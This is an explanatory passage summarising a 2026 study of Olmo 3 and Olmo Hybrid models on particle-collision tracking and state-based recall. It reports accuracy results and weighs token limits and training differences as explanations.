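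Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, examined this in versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. The Instruct versions answered directly, with at most 40 tokens. The Think versions, which were trained in written reasoning, could use up to 6,000. In one task, the models had to track the velocities of colliding particles and choose one particle's final velocity from four options. Because the particles have equal mass, they exchange velocities when they collide, so the task amounts to tracking swaps among many objects.

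Both Instruct models scored between 27% and 40% at every difficulty, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Both Think models were close to perfect on short problems, but their scores diverged beyond 16 particles and 16 collisions. With 32 of each, Olmo 3 Think scored 49% and the hybrid 93%. With 64 of each, and with missing answers counted as wrong, they scored 3% and 45% respectively.

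The other task was state-based recall, which used a table of planets instead of the list of bits. Among the Instruct models, the hybrid did better on easy and moderate problems, and both fell to chance on hard ones. The Think models could handle much harder problems, but both eventually declined, and neither was clearly better. Olmo 3 was not clearly more robust on either task.

State tracking alone may not explain the large difference on collisions. At the hardest setting, the hybrid was right about 97% of the time when it gave a valid answer, so most of its failures were missing answers. Writing down all 64 velocities after each of 64 collisions takes 4,096 numbers, which with separators would probably exceed the 6,000-token limit. Recording only the two velocities that change in each collision would fit easily. A model that writes more per step could therefore fail even if it tracks the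 particles correctly. The hybrid versions are also labelled as supervised fine-tuning checkpoints, while the Olmo 3 versions are not, so differences in later training may have affected how much each model wrote. Testing both models with the same reasoning training and a much higher token limit would separate these explanations.
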